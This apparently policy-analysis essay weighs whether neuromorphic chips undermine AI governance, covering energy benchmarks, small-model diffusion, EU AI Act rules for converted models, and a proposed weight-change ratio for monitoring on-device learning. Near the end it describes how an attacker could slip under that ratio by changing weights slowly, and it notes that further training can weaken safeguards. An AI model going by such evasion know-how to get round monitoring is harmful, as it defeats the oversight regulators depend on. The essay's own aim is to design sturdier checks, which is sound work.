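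The energy savings themselves are often smaller than they look. Kashif and colleagues cite an IBM test in which 16 NorthPole cards ran a 3-billion-parameter model and produced 42.19 tokens per second per watt, compared with 0.58 for an H100. That is a 73-fold advantage, but NorthPole processed 28 sequences at once and the GPU only one. If the GPU had handled 28 at the same speed for each, it would have produced:

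406 · 28 / 700 ≈ 16 tokens per second per watt

NorthPole's lead would then be about 2.6-fold. This estimate favours the GPU in one way, because it leaves out the 28 sets of stored context the GPU would also have to read, but GPUs in data centres often work with much larger batches.

Conventional chips are also improving. Nvidia's Rubin rack can perform about twice as many 4-bit operations per watt as the earlier GB200 rack, so a twofold or threefold lead in efficiency equals only one or two generations of GPUs.

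The choice of model can affect cost more than the choice of chip. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Part of that difference is the provider's profit margin, but the difference is far larger than any neuromorphic saving measured on a language model.

### Phone-sized models

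Energy use matters much more on a battery-powered device. A phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours. At the 405 millijoules per token that Abreu and colleagues measured for their 370-million-parameter model on Loihi 2, that is enough to generate 133,000 tokens. At the 720 to 1,200 millijoules that similar-sized models used on a Jetson, it is enough for 45,000 to 75,000. A device with a single user also can't collect large batches, so the GPU loses its main advantage.

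The claim that neuromorphic chips lower the cost of inference is most convincing here. The saving is still modest, and the Loihi 2 system needed 24 chips and nearly 17 watts, which is too much for a phone. A commercial chip could well do better.

Controls that depend on central providers already fail to cover small models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer GPU matched frontier performance within a year. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, with no signal. A neuromorphic chip might let such a model run all day in a drone or a hearing aid. That would spread small models to more devices, but it wouldn't remove any control that now works on them.

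### Trillion-parameter models

The largest open-weight models are poorly suited to chips that keep every weight in on-chip memory. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an earlier version of Raschka's leading model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would require at least 7,300 NorthPole cards, or about 25 racks. Scaling up from IBM's Granite system, which also leaves room for context, gives 102 racks drawing 3 megawatts.

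A GB200 GPU has nearly 200 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them could hold the same weights. The NorthPole installation would serve many more users, but someone who wants a private copy of a frontier-sized model would find the GPUs far easier to buy and hide. Today's neuromorphic designs therefore make inference more centralized for models this large.

A neuromorphic chip with plenty of cheap external memory would avoid the problem but lose much of its energy saving. Until someone builds one that is still more efficient than a GPU, the argument fails for the largest models.

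The spread of abilities from large models to small ones is therefore a bigger threat to these controls than neuromorphic hardware. An ability that appears in a closed model reaches open-weight models in roughly three to seven months, and Epoch AI's result suggests that it reaches consumer GPUs within about a year. Governments that rely on checks by cloud companies and model providers should base their plans on that one-year estimate. Neuromorphic chips could later bring the same abilities to battery-powered devices.

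### The benefits of cheap local inference

AISI lists advantages of open-weight models that people can run themselves. Users don't have to send their data to the model's provider, they can adapt the model to their own work, and no company can change or withdraw it. A hospital could summarize patients' records without sending them outside the hospital. Local models also work without an internet connection, as on the cassava farms.

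Lower energy use would help too, especially in devices that process audio or video continuously. Loihi 2 saved far more energy in Shoesmith and colleagues' spoken-word tests than it has on language models.

When a model runs on a user's own device, no provider can see the prompts, which protects privacy but also removes oversight. Requiring local devices to report prompts would remove much of the privacy benefit, and people with open weights and their own hardware could avoid the requirement. It makes more sense to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing their weights, and to leave private use of harmless models alone.

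### A converted model under EU rules

A hybrid pipeline can turn an existing model into a spiking one with very little extra training, which raises the question of who is responsible for the converted model. The European Commission treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test in its guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

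SpikingBrain-7B falls far below that limit. Its conversion took about 6.3 × 10^21 operations, and a third of the compute for Qwen2.5, the model it started from, is about 2.5 × 10^23, or 40 times as much. When a modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a fixed limit:

| Original model | Limit for the modification, in operations |
|---|---|
| Training compute known | One third of the original |
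| Unknown, without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Unknown, with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 |

SpikingBrain-7B would be below all three limits. If conversion needed 1% of the original compute, converting a model trained with 10^26 operations would take 10^24. The Act presumes that a model trained with 10^26 operations has systemic risk, so only the first and last limits could apply, and the conversion would be below both. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the limit as deliberately high so that most developers can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties.

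This is reasonable for capabilities, because conversion usually makes a model slightly worse. But compute is a poor measure of the other changes. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards, and a version that runs on cheap devices may reach many more people.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines clearly assign responsibility for modifications below the limit. This implies that the duty stays with the original provider. Alibaba would then be responsible for another team's conversion of Qwen2.5, which it may never have examined. Open-source models without systemic risk are also exempt from many of the documentation requirements, so there may be no technical file to update.

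The gap is only partial. A company that builds the converted model into a product may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system. The guidelines are also not legally binding, and the Commission says it will look at each case individually, so it could decide that a particular conversion was significant despite its low compute.

The rules could also require anyone who releases a converted version of a model with systemic risk to repeat the original safety tests and publish the results. The tests would mostly require inference, and they would detect lost safeguards, which a compute limit can't do.

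### A chip that keeps learning after its assessment

If a neuromorphic chip changes a model's weights after the model has been assessed, the results may no longer apply. Kashif and colleagues argue that this makes existing audits and certificates obsolete, and that neuromorphic systems also fall outside compute thresholds.

The argument about audits is partly right, but the evidence doesn't support the claim about thresholds. The thresholds count training operations, but the evidence comes from an inference test on NorthPole, whose weights are fixed.

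Learning after deployment is a problem, though so far a small one. The largest networks that have learned on neuromorphic chips have a few hundred thousand weights, so the devices affected are more likely to be heart monitors and robots than chatbots. Ordinary computers can also keep training a model after the model has been assessed.

One of the two measurements Kashif and colleagues propose is the energy a chip uses per inference on a standard benchmark. They compare 0.0025 millijoules for reading a handwritten digit on a Loihi chip with 10 to 30 millijoules on GPUs. A regulator could use this measurement to identify chips that run local inference with little energy, but not to determine what a model can do or whether it has changed. The benchmark would also have to set a fixed batch size to avoid comparisons like the 73-fold figure for NorthPole.

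Ansari rates energy monitoring during inference as speculative because none of the providers he examined offers it. But he means metering every request, and requiring a single published laboratory result for each chip would be much easier.

The other proposal is the weight-change ratio:

WTR = ΔW_flags / W_total

Many neuromorphic chips can raise a flag whenever a learning rule changes a weight, so a log could record the fraction of a chip's weights that changed during a given period without revealing the weights themselves. If that fraction rose above a set limit, the operator could slow or isolate the system.

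The ratio counts changed weights without measuring how much they matter. Hajizada and colleagues' object recognizer on Loihi 2 has up to 384,000 trainable weights and stores a new example in 1,280 of them, so learning to recognize a new object can produce a ratio of only 0.33%. Changing every weight by the smallest possible step would produce a ratio of 100%, yet might not change any of the recognizer's answers.

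An attacker could also stay under a 1% limit by working slowly. At 0.33% per period, 300 periods would be enough to replace every weight in that system. The log would have to record the total change since the assessment, and the device's owner must not be able to edit it.

The ratio works best as an alarm on a device that isn't supposed to learn, where any value above zero means something is wrong. For a device that is supposed to learn, an assessor needs to know what it may learn. Article 43 of the EU's AI Act already takes this approach with high-risk systems. Changes that the provider planned and included in the original assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment.

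A provider could apply that rule by freezing most of the network, limiting the part that learns, and regularly testing the device on a fixed set of examples. In Hajizada's system, the image model that extracts features never changes, so only the stored examples would need repeated checks. If the device failed, the operator could restore the last approved copy of its weights. This is straightforward on a digital chip, where the weights are numbers in memory, but harder on an analog array, because noise and drift prevent an exact copy. The provider would therefore have to retest an analog device after restoring it.
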